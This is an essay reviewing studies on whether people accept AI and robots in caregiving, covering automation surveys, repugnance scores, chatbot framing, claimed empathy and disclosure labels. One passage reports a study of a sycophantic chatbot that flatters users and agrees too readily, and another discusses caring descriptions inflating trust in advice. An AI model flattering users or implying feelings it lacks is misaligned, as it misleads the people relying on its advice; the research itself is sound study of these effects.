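Londoño and colleagues conclude that caregivers favour robots for logistics and physically demanding work over tasks with close personal interaction, but the ratings only partly support this. The delivery robot did well, but the lifting robot was among the lowest rated, and the highest ratings went to an exoskeleton that patients wear against their bodies. All four robots scored well, and the type of robot accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any of the ratings the researchers tested. None was designed to provide comfort or company, so the scores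 can't show how caregivers would compare lifting with emotional care.

In written comments about the lifting robot, people mostly worried about accidents: "I would only be afraid of it hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning." Empathy came up more with the robot that monitors vital signs, because a nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure can also talk to her and reassure her. Some feared that nurses would lose the skill of checking vital signs themselves. Participants were also sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might become frightened because they didn't understand what the machine was.

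Participants in Mexico and Chile gave the robots higher overall ratings than those in the US but were less likely to say they would use them in the next two years. They often mentioned cost and unequal access, so the difference may be due more to hospital budgets than to beliefs.

Participants disagreed about how robots would affect patients' dignity. One thought that patients might lose dignity if a machine moved them instead of a human. Others expected a robot to spare patients the embarrassment of depending on another person for help with their bodies. So for some intimate tasks, a patient may prefer a helper that has no mind to notice her. The match score doesn't capture this preference because it measures only whether AI has enough of each trait, not whether a human has too much.

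## Would better AI remove the objection?

A caregiver who fears that a lifting robot will drop a patient might change her mind after a few years without accidents, but one who thinks patients deserve to be lifted by human hands would not. *Performance or Principle* (2025), a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, separates objections about performance, which covers things like accuracy, reliability, speed and cost, from objections of principle.

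Asking people whether they agree with a principle doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, measured, for example, whether people agreed that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Someone could agree and still drop her objection if she learned that the weapons killed fewer civilians. According to the paper, detecting such objections would require questions that vary the expected results.

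Researchers can also look at the reasons people give. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts written answers, including answers about AI replacing workers, into cost-benefit reasoning and rule-based reasoning. But a person who complains about errors may still object after the errors stop. A more direct test is to ask people to suppose that the AI outperforms humans and see who still objects.

### How far support rose

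Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each person saw the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly chosen jobs. For each job, they said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should assist workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. They then answered again while imagining AI that "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost. This description of the method comes from *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a set of seminar slides that quotes the paper.

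The share of occupations with majority support for automation rose from 30% (about 280 jobs) with current AI to 58% (about 550) with better and cheaper AI. Most of the resistance to automating those extra jobs was therefore about performance or cost.

These percentages are of occupations, not people. Each job had only about 25 raters, so a job that went from 12 supporters to 13 would have gained majority support. The number of people who support automation may have risen much less than the number of jobs with majority support.

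The order of the questions may also have made the increase larger. Everyone considered current AI first and improved AI immediately afterwards, which draws attention to the improvement. In Bigman and Gray's research, too, success rates mattered reliably only when participants compared the machine directly with a doctor. Riley warns that people may be less comfortable with automation once it happens.

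Support for AI as an assistant was much higher, at 94% with current AI and almost 96% with better AI. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on a Shanghai university's website about the survey, describes these as percentages of respondents. They may instead be percentages of occupations, like the study's other main results.

### The jobs that people call off limits

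Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong in itself, however well the AI performs. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another was that they would feel betrayed if they found out AI was doing work in this job.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists average scores from both ends of the scale:

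| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Nurses, doctors and home care aides are not on the list. If the list shows the five highest and five lowest scores, all three must fall between 2.54 and 5.52, a range too wide to infer much about people's opinions.

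About 12% of occupations counted as morally repugnant, meaning that their average score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. With 25 raters, that margin is wide. Assuming the scores for a typical job had a spread of 1.5 points, the margin would be about 0.6, so a job would need an average of roughly 4.6. With ten times as many raters, an average of 4.2 would be enough. The 12% therefore includes only jobs that scored clearly above the midpoint, and a larger survey would probably find more.

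Around 42% of occupations lacked majority support even with better AI, so about 30% of all occupations were neither clearly repugnant nor ones that most raters would hand over to AI. Sports medicine physicians, bakers and nuclear reactor operators seem to be in this group. If other doctors are too, people's reluctance about AI doctors is much less absolute than their reluctance about AI childcare. But it is risky to generalise from one medical specialty.

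Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* says that the protected jobs share "common threads of caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking, and spiritual leadership". Empathy could explain why therapists and childcare workers are protected, but it hardly explains why athletes are. People who watch a race presumably want to see what a human body can do. The high score for administrative law judges also suggests that something besides warmth is involved, as did Dong and colleagues' results for judges.

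People may also object because they want to protect workers' incomes. If they mainly wanted to protect the poorest workers, they should object most to automating low-paid jobs. But Friis and Riley found that people tend to resist automation more in better-paid jobs, although childcare is an exception.

Even for repugnant jobs, many people would accept some help from AI. If the 94% figure refers to occupations, only 6% lacked majority support for AI assistance, so at least half of the 12% that were off limits had it. This seems inconsistent with the statement about feeling betrayed. Perhaps participants pictured software writing up a therapist's notes when they thought about assistance, and a machine running the session when they thought about betrayal.

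Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they use generative AI at work, and found that they set limits task by task. One academic would get the key points for a lecture from AI but wouldn't have it write the whole lecture, because then the lecture would no longer be her contribution. A single score for a whole job, such as therapist or nurse, may hide similar distinctions between tasks.

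### People who say that benefits would not change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of representative samples of Americans on how far they treat AI as a matter of right and wrong. Few participants opposed the applications they were asked about, but most of those who did said their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of each of three applications, AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, disregarded the possible risks and benefits. Of these, only companionship involves something like care, and none involves a nurse or a therapist.

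The research also found that people who moralise one use of AI tend to moralise the others, and that a single underlying attitude explained the answers better than separate concerns about each use. This is a problem for the idea that people object to AI companions because companions should feel something, since the same people also tend to object to legal AI, where feeling matters less. But the finding only shows which people object most. They may still object to some uses more than others, as the repugnance scores for clergy and file clerks suggest.

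People often predict their own reactions badly, so saying that nothing would change your mind is weak evidence that nothing would. The paper's last study therefore measured behaviour, giving participants from the earlier surveys a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. They used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they scored on moralisation. This suggests that people with moral objections gave up a real advantage, although grading is very different from care, and they might also have trusted the AI's grades less.

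### What makes a use of AI acceptable

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) gives a less absolute picture. The Swedish-led team asked 589 US adults about 100 uses of AI. For each of 12 uses, participants ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7. About 70 people rated each use.

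Five of the uses are clearly about care or support. The last four columns show the percentage of raters who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that cares for children, including feeding and changing nappies | 1.89 | 86 | 15 | 78 | 11 |
| A robot that cares for an elderly parent, including company and hygiene | 2.82 | 68 | 43 | 55 | 14 |
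| An AI psychologist as the main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 81 | 35 | 42 | 4 |
| Emotional support from AI in personal crises | 4.25 | 37 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| A daily assistant for people with cognitive disabilities | 5.62 | 36 | 83 | 11 | 2 |

More people found emotional support from AI unnatural than found the AI psychologist unnatural, but people also rated emotional support as much less risky, more beneficial, and more acceptable overall. Only 4% called it dishonest. If people mainly objected to a machine pretending to feel, that number should be higher.

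Across all 100 uses, the five qualities explained 91% of the variation in average acceptability. Some of this relationship may be circular, because a person who dislikes a use can tick "risky" to justify the dislike. When Eriksson and colleagues removed this problem by averaging the perceptions of supporters and opponents, the qualities still explained 47% of the variation.

For personal uses of AI, the paper's formula starts at 3.90 and adds 2.72 times the share of people who see a benefit. It subtracts 1.04 times the share who see risk, 1.59 times the share who find the use unnatural, 1.16 times the share who find it dishonest, and 0.11 times the share who think it reduces accountability. The formula gives 1.99 for the childcare robot, close to the actual value of 1.89.

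The same formula gives a rough estimate of how better AI might affect acceptability. If everyone saw the childcare robot as beneficial and nobody saw any risk, but just as many people as before found it unnatural and dishonest, its predicted acceptability would be 5.2, well above the midpoint of 4. By this estimate, better performance would make the robot acceptable to most people even in childcare, which has the second-highest score on Friis and Riley's list.

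The calculation can't show whether better AI would remove the objection, because the formula describes differences between uses, and making one use safer might not raise its acceptability by the same amount. The survey also included no use that everyone saw as beneficial, let alone one that most people found unnatural. But the calculation does show that a low rating for today's childcare robot is compatible with either kind of objection. Eriksson and colleagues asked only about the uses as described and didn't ask anyone to imagine AI that was better than a human.

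They didn't ask about feeling either. Some people may have ticked "unnatural" because a robot that comforts a child feels nothing for her. But 87% also ticked it for merging a pet with AI to make the pet more intelligent, so the word covers much more than a lack of empathy.

### When a principle depends on a belief about feeling

None of these results shows what people imagine when they think of better AI. A participant in Friis and Riley's survey might picture a machine that never loses sight of a toddler, notices every fever and teaches reading very well. Participants aren't told that it is fond of the child. Ladak and colleagues' ratings of AI systems also suggest that people don't assume a more capable machine feels more.

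Two hypothetical women, Ana and Beth, reject AI childcare however skilled the AI is. Ana thinks small children need someone who loves them, and she believes machines can't love. Beth thinks raising children is a job for human beings, and she would turn away even a machine that loved them. Both would refuse the improved AI in the survey, and both could score 6 on the repugnance scale. But Ana's refusal depends on a descriptive belief about AI, so she might accept AI childcare if she became convinced that a machine could love a child.

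Ana believes that carers should love the children they look after. This principle rules out AI carers only when combined with her belief that machines feel nothing, so she is not objecting to AI itself.

A respondent might also reject the survey's premise that the AI outperforms a human childcare worker. If she counts affection as part of the job, an AI without affection can't do it better than a human. Her objection would then be about performance, although the survey would record it as one of principle.

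*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) draws a similar distinction in economics, between aversion that comes from beliefs about an algorithm's ability and a plain dislike of choosing an algorithm. Ana's objection fits neither category neatly, because it involves a belief about what the AI feels rather than what it can do.

Most of the evidence on whether people would accept AI more if it could feel comes from outside care. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people were more willing to use algorithms for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more human-like in their emotional abilities. This fits the empathy explanation, but the more emotional algorithms may also have seemed more competent, since the paper argues that people wrongly think algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. Making Bigman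 and Gray's HealthComp emotionally expressive barely raised approval of it, though participants still didn't believe it felt much.

### An experiment that could tell

To find out whether people are more like Ana or Beth, researchers would have to vary performance and feeling independently. They could randomly assign participants to read about one of four childcare systems. The system would look after children either as well as a good human worker or clearly better, and it would either feel nothing or share the children's feelings and care about them. All four systems would understand children's emotions equally well, since a system that missed a child's distress could hardly match a good worker.

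The answers would differ according to what lies behind the objection:

| Reason for objecting | Effect of better performance alone | Effect of feeling alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI isn't good enough at the job | Approval rises | Little change |
| AI doesn't feel (Ana) | Little change | Approval rises |
| The job should stay human (Beth) | Little change | Little change |

Some people might approve only of the system that both feels and outperforms humans. The experiment needs all four versions to detect them. It should also include other jobs. If feeling raised approval for therapists and childcare workers but not for file clerks or athletes, that would be good evidence that people want empathy in jobs that require it.

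Convincing participants that an AI has feelings would be hard, since HealthComp's own claim to have emotions did little to persuade them. They might find it easier to suppose that scientists had settled the question than to believe a machine's claim. Researchers would also have to check what each person believed about both the system's feelings and its performance. Otherwise, seeming to feel could make the system look more capable, as may have happened with the emotional algorithms.

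A machine with feelings might raise a new objection. If it can love a child, it can presumably be lonely or exhausted, and some participants may think it wrong to make it work all night. Their disapproval would look like Beth's, so the researchers would need to ask whether they were worried about the child or the machine.

A fifth group could read about a human childcare worker who does the job as well as the AI but feels nothing for the children. Ana should object to this worker too. If most people accept the worker but reject the AI, its lack of feeling can't be their whole objection.

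## Do beliefs change when the system is described differently?

In the previous section's example, Ana refuses AI childcare because she believes that machines can't love. If a few sentences about the machine could change that belief, she might stop refusing. Companies already describe their chatbots in different ways, as tools, assistants or friends. Researchers call this framing, which here means describing the same system in different words. Unlike the author labels discussed earlier, these descriptions make clear that the system is AI and change only what kind of AI it seems to be.

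Describing a system differently could change what people believe about AI, how they rate a particular conversation, or whether they think care should come from a human. Suppose a clinic tells patients that its chatbot cares how they are doing. One patient might conclude that AI can care about people. Another might still believe it can't, but rate her own conversation as warmer. Both could still think that a human should provide the care.

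### Telling users what a chatbot wants

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which people were given different accounts of a mental health chatbot's motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants talked to a chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, some read that it had no motives, some that it cared about their well-being, and some that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

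The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction* gives the average ratings, out of 7, from the 160 people who talked to GPT-3:

| Statement rated | Told "no motives" | Told "caring" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is empathetic | 4.15 | 5.24 | 3.88 |
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.59 | 5.13 | 3.81 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.89 | 4.83 | 3.83 |
| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 4.52 | 3.58 |

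Describing the system as caring raised perceived empathy by about 1.1 points (d = 0.6) compared with the neutral description. Describing it as manipulative lowered trust by 0.8 points but perceived empathy by only 0.3. This makes some sense, because a skilled manipulator also has to understand people. A single question about being "empathetic" can't show which component of empathy participants had in mind.

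With ELIZA, the descriptions made no reliable difference to trust or perceived empathy, apparently because a kind description can't make up for nonsensical replies. Its empathy ratings stayed below 2 in all three groups, and participants strongly agreed that its replies often made no sense.

MIT News reports that 88% of people who read the caring description believed it, as did 79% of those who read the neutral one and 44% of those who read the manipulative one. The 44% figure is doubtful. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the number of people who gave them can be worked out from the averages in the supplement, and only 16 GPT-3 users seem to have decided that the chatbot was manipulative. Since 52 had read that it was, at most 31% of them can have believed it. The 88% must refer to GPT-3 alone, because only 15 of ELIZA's 150 users thought it was caring.

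Pataranutaporn also describes a feedback loop in which users who think the chatbot cares write more positively, and it responds more positively in turn. The supplement provides better evidence for a negative loop. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot had manipulative motives, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it had caring motives, the users' messages showed no trend, and the chatbot's became slightly more positive on one of two measures. But the negative trend comes from the same 16 people who perceived manipulative motives, and they may have become suspicious because the conversation was going badly.

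Anat Perry had argued that AI empathy loses its appeal once people learn where it came from. In their reply, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) cite this experiment as evidence that attitudes to artificial empathy can change. The experiment only partly supports their claim. People rated one chatbot as more empathetic after reading that it cared, but they weren't asked whether AI in general can care. Some may have thought this chatbot was an exception, or used "empathetic" to mean that it behaved kindly.

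GPT-3 is also old by now. The contrast with ELIZA suggests that a description has more effect when the chatbot is good enough to make the description believable, so the effect could be larger with a current model. But it could also be smaller, because many people can now judge from their own experience of chatbots.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to measuring the general belief. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI or computing to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one as tools for particular tasks, and one as companions with intentions of their own. The fourth group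 watched nothing. Everyone then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

These were the average ratings out of 7:

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers must have drawn some of their own conclusions. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference, perhaps because most people already think of language models as machines or tools.

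An emotional rating of 2.15 is still close to the bottom of the scale. The companion video made people somewhat less sure that language models feel nothing, but that would hardly be enough for Ana. People who watched it also trusted language models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. This is weaker evidence about feelings than it seems, because the five "emotional" capacities in the replication were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. In the first study, people's ratings of these had tended to rise and fall with their ratings of emotions, but none of them is a feeling.

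The second study also had participants answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had watched. Those who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta gave language models lower cognitive ratings than those who only watched the video (5.41 against 5.83). Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, which may have lowered the ratings, but a few minutes of use still seem to have undone part of the video's effect. Relying on a chatbot for facts is very different from confiding in one, and Chen and colleagues note that descriptions may have a different effect when the conversation is more personal.

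### Does it help to call a chatbot warm?

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's 2019 research on algorithms that seem able to handle emotion is an early example of describing algorithms as humanlike. They measured people's willingness to use an algorithm, so the finding doesn't show that anyone came to believe that algorithms feel. The research also predates ChatGPT, and people can now judge a chatbot's emotional skill by talking to it.

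*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), a study from the University of Augsburg, suggests that warmth may not be the most persuasive quality to mention, even for a medical chatbot. In the study, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version of the article emphasised progress and the other emphasised risks. Within each version, the chatbot was described as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

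The table shows how much each combination raised trust in the AI, on a 7-point scale, compared with the risk article that didn't describe the chatbot's character. The figures are calculated from the paper's statistical model for a reader with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| How the article described the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| No description of its character | 0 | +0.43 |
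| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The descriptions helped when the article was about risks but added nothing when it was already positive, so one piece of reassurance seems to have been enough. The word "empathetic" did no better than "precise", and its effect was no longer statistically significant after Silva Luna and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. However, the trust questions emphasised qualities such as precision and reliability, which probably favoured the machine-like description.

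In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, framed in terms of either risk or progress, then asked a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The chatbot was either Kai, which had a human picture and wrote warmly, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and wrote concisely. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai (by 0.54 points) but didn't trust it more. The article's framing had no direct effect on how they judged the chatbot, which again suggests that using a system can outweigh what people have read beforehand.

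Neither experiment measured whether people believed the chatbot had empathy. Readers may have trusted a "warm" chatbot more because they expected it to be pleasant to use.

### When the chatbot claims to feel

A chatbot can also describe itself. Every time it writes "I'm so sorry", it implies something about what it is, and users may not believe it. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, tested this with 355 people who imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms. They answered a chatbot's questions about their symptoms and received a list of likely causes. The dialogue was the same for everyone, except that three of the four versions added a few empathic sentences:

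- "Feeling with" the patient: "I can empathize well with your situation now."
- "Feeling for" the patient: "I am sorry to hear that."
- Practical help: "I will give my best to help you."

Participants rated how warm and how authentic the chatbot was, with authenticity meaning how little it seemed to be faking its identity or acting a certain way just to please them. Seitz then repeated the experiment with 345 people and a chatbot that had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a doctor. In a third study, 361 people watched a text conversation between a patient and someone they believed was a human physician.

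| Added sentences | Warmth, plain chatbot | Authenticity, plain chatbot | Authenticity, "Jan" | Authenticity, physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.97 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with | 4.91 | 4.42 | 4.19 | 5.20 |
| Feeling for | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| Practical help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 5.02 |

All three kinds of sentence made the plain chatbot, Jan and the physician seem warmer. But claims of feeling made both chatbots, though not the physician, seem clearly less authentic, as one would expect if people believe that machines feel nothing. The comparison with the physician is imperfect because those participants watched a conversation rather than taking part in one.

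Offers of practical help lowered the plain chatbot's perceived authenticity about half as much as claims of feeling did. They had no reliable effect on Jan's, perhaps partly because the name and photograph had already made Jan seem less authentic, leaving less room for a further drop. "I will give my best to help you" expresses a wish to help, which is close to motivational empathy, but it doesn't claim any feeling. People seem readier to accept this from a machine than a claim to share their worry.

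Adding empathic sentences did not, overall, change how much people trusted either chatbot or wanted to use it. Seitz suggests that warmth raised trust while the loss of authenticity lowered it, so the two effects cancelled out. That is plausible, but the experiments randomised only the sentences, so they can't prove that warmth and authenticity were responsible.

Seitz's "feeling with" messages combined understanding a patient (cognitive empathy) with sharing her feelings (emotional empathy). Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, prompting a chatbot to express low, moderate or high levels of each. The 57 participants in this part of the study, mostly students, talked to every version of the chatbot and rated each one out of 7.

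More emotional empathy made the chatbot seem more human-like, by about half a point, but no more trustworthy. More cognitive empathy raised both ratings, human-likeness by about a third of a point and trust by about half a point. Increasing either kind of empathy from moderate to high added nothing. These results resemble those of the label experiments, where people gave AI nearly full credit for understanding but less for sharing or caring.

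It is hard to tell whether a machine's account of itself changes people's beliefs about its mind. Bigman and Gray's HealthComp claimed to have emotions, but this did little to change people's minds. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people read samples of a chatbot's conversation and judged how likely it was to be conscious. They gave higher ratings to chatbots that reflected on their own thinking or showed emotion, and lower ratings to those that displayed knowledge. This is a correlation, and the participants may have been judging how human the text sounded.

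Some chatbots also show users their "thinking" before they reply, a less direct form of self-description. In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (2026), showing emotionally supportive thinking rather than none raised the chatbot's average empathy score from 45.8 to 55.6. Thinking that emphasised expertise raised a separate score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Users may have taken the visible thinking as a sign of attention, or liked having more supportive text to read.

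### When the chatbot says it is only an AI

If false claims of feeling seem fake, designers could instead have a chatbot say that it has no feelings. The closest evidence is on chatbots that say they are AI. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to generate 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI when this was relevant. In others, it claimed to have emotions, called the user "my darling", dismissed the user's feelings, or did one of a dozen other things.

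In the first study, 628 US adults rated these conversations without knowing that a model had written both sides. They found chatbots that said they were AI less likable than chatbots with no special instructions, and were less willing to rely on them for information. Chatbots that claimed emotions were not rated reliably higher or lower on any measure. Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user had the worst results.

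So even a true statement about being AI can make a chatbot less appealing. But a chatbot that says it is an AI has not said that it lacks feelings. The raters were also reading someone else's conversation, and a user who is upset might react differently. The analysis left out conversations in which users asked about the AI, although that is when a chatbot would most naturally explain what it lacks. A better test would give people in distress the same supportive reply with or without a sentence denying that the chatbot has feelings. Researchers could then see whether the denial makes the reply seem more honest, colder or both.

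WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that states including New York and California want companies to remind users that chatbots are not real. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue against assuming that such reminders will protect people. Someone who seeks out a chatbot for conversation already knows that it isn't human, and reminding an isolated person of this may only add to their distress.

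Laestadius and Campos-Castillo offer this as an argument, not an experimental result. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says they want researchers to find the best wording for reminders and study how reminders affect emotional dependence. Laestadius adds in The Independent that researchers also need to learn when to pause them. If they are right, a true reminder can still do harm when it comes at the wrong time.

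A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The labels affected how participants saw the chatbot, but not how far they thought they had been in the right. A patient might similarly accept that a chatbot doesn't care about her and be just as swayed by its sympathy.

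### Whether any of this changes who should provide care

The table sorts the main experiments by what participants judged.

| Study | What participants judged | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mental capacities of language models | Belief about AI |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | One chatbot's motives, empathy and trustworthiness | Belief about one system; rating of an exchange |
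| Silva Luna and colleagues | Trust in an AI system, and connection with a chatbot | Rating of a system |
| Castelo and colleagues | Willingness to use algorithms | Neither belief nor rating, but intended use |
| Seitz | A chatbot's warmth and authenticity | Rating of an exchange |
| Kadambi and colleagues | A chatbot's human-likeness and trustworthiness | Rating of an exchange |
| Anthis, Díaz and Shelby | Chatbots in other people's conversations | Rating of an exchange |
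| Bigman and Gray | HealthComp's capacity to feel, and whether it should decide | Belief about one system; close to a normative belief |

None of these researchers asked directly whether care should come from a human. Bigman and Gray came closest by asking whether it was acceptable for HealthComp to decide on an operation. But participants still thought that HealthComp felt very little, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they were convinced that it could feel.

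Longoni and colleagues found that people stopped resisting medical AI when it was described as personalised. That description probably eased a worry about performance, since it promised better treatment for the individual patient. It would give Beth no reason to change her mind, because she thinks raising children is a job for human beings.

The effects on ratings may also come partly from the design of the experiments. Participants who read that a chatbot cares about them, and then rate its empathy, can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. Pataranutaporn's survey even asked them whether the statement had influenced them. But participants accepted the manipulative description less readily than the caring one, and were less ready to call ELIZA caring than to call GPT-3 caring. Neither difference should have appeared if they had simply been repeating what they had read, so guessing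 is unlikely to explain everything.

It is less clear how long the effects last. Most of these experiments used a single description and measured its effect straight away. Outside the laboratory, a description on a clinic's website would compete with conflicting ones from advertisers, journalists and friends, and with people's own conversations with chatbots. Those conversations can change how much empathy people see in chatbots without any new description. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that perceived empathy rose by about 35% among people who kept using chatbots for social and emotional purposes, more than in a comparison group. The rise was 57% among ChatGPT users, whose initial ratings were the lowest for any chatbot in the study.

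### The cost of a flattering description

Even a small or brief effect could matter when a patient is deciding whether to follow advice. In Pataranutaporn's experiment, people who read that GPT-3 cared about them rated its mental health advice almost one point more effective than people who read that it had no motives. Both groups used the same chatbot, so the description raised confidence in the advice without improving it. MIT News notes that such statements could lead people to trust a system too much and follow it when it is wrong.

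The researchers suggest, however, that believing an AI is empathetic could help patients in mental health treatment. If a patient talks more openly because she thinks the chatbot cares, she may get more out of the conversation. But a clinic that relies on this has to keep her believing something the clinic has no good reason to think is true, and she may feel cheated when she finds out. Laurie Clarke's reaction to her therapist's email shows how quickly a kind message can lose its value after such a discovery.

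Honest descriptions have received less attention. A clinic could say, if true, that its chatbot is available at night, remembers what patients tell it, and will suggest ways to cope. Seitz found that offers of practical help made a chatbot seem almost as warm as claims of feeling did, and less fake, but didn't make people more willing to use it. Patients who want someone to care about them will notice that the description doesn't mention caring, and some may ask whether a person is involved.

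## Does it help to say that a human is involved?

Hospitals that use AI to answer patients can often say truthfully that a person is involved, because a clinician reads and corrects the draft before it goes out. If patients rate AI replies lower because AI can't care about them, mentioning a doctor should make the replies seem somewhat more empathetic.

Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde tested this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. In their first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities read four short exchanges from a health website, in which patients asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, and received answers. Everyone read the same answers, but a third believed that a doctor had written them, a third that AI had, and a third that a doctor had worked with AI.

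Participants rated advice labelled as a doctor's as more empathic than advice labelled "AI" (d = 0.27) or "joint" (d = 0.26). Empathy ratings for the AI and joint labels did not clearly differ. The doctor's involvement didn't make the advice seem more reliable either. All three groups found the advice equally easy to understand, so mentioning AI didn't lower every rating.

The joint label was the only true one. ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a doctor had edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy.

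The first study had 350 people in each group, so it could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.15 from adding the doctor, roughly half the size of the drop caused by the AI label. But the second study found the same pattern in 1,230 UK adults who matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. These participants were also less willing to follow the advice under either AI label than under the doctor label (d of at least 0.31).

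At the end, participants could save a link to the website that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so in the "doctor" and "AI" groups and 23% in the "joint" group, differences small enough to be due to chance. People may be curious about a service even if they would hesitate to follow its advice.

### Replies that a doctor has checked

The Duke experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to what hospitals do. Its "AI" label stated that text generation software had helped to create the message, which was then "checked for accuracy by Dr. T before being sent". The "human" label stated that Dr. T had written everything without such software.

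The supplement published by Cavalier and colleagues gives the effects on all three ratings, in points on a 5-point scale:

| Rating | Gain from AI's wording | Cost of AI label, against "human" label | Cost of AI label, against no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Information is useful | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Feel cared for | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The AI label lowered all three ratings slightly. The drop was largest for feeling cared for, as one would expect if people miss empathy, but the three drops are too close to rank with confidence. With the AI label, 78% of ratings indicated satisfaction, compared with 82% with the human label. Ratings of feeling cared for were still about 0.24 points higher for AI drafts labelled as AI than for doctors' messages labelled as human.

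No group was told that AI alone had written the message, so this doesn't show whether Dr. T's check reassured anyone.

AI also had the lead partly because the doctors wrote so briefly. When a patient reported that the pharmacy had never received a prescription, the doctor replied only, "Sure, will send it over now." The AI apologised, explained what to do next and praised the patient's diligence.

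*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* reports a trial in which emergency eye patients didn't know who had written their discharge explanations. Patients rated the clinician's text 0.33 points higher for empathy than GPT-5's on a 5-point scale, and found the two about equally clear, useful and trustworthy. So a hospital can't assume that an AI draft will be warm enough to make up for being labelled as AI-written.

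Wording the disclosure differently might reduce its negative effect. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five statements by how comfortable each made them feel. The largest share, 33%, put "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first. Another version said that Dr. T had reviewed and edited the message using "artificial intelligence". Only 9% put it first, and 35% put it last.

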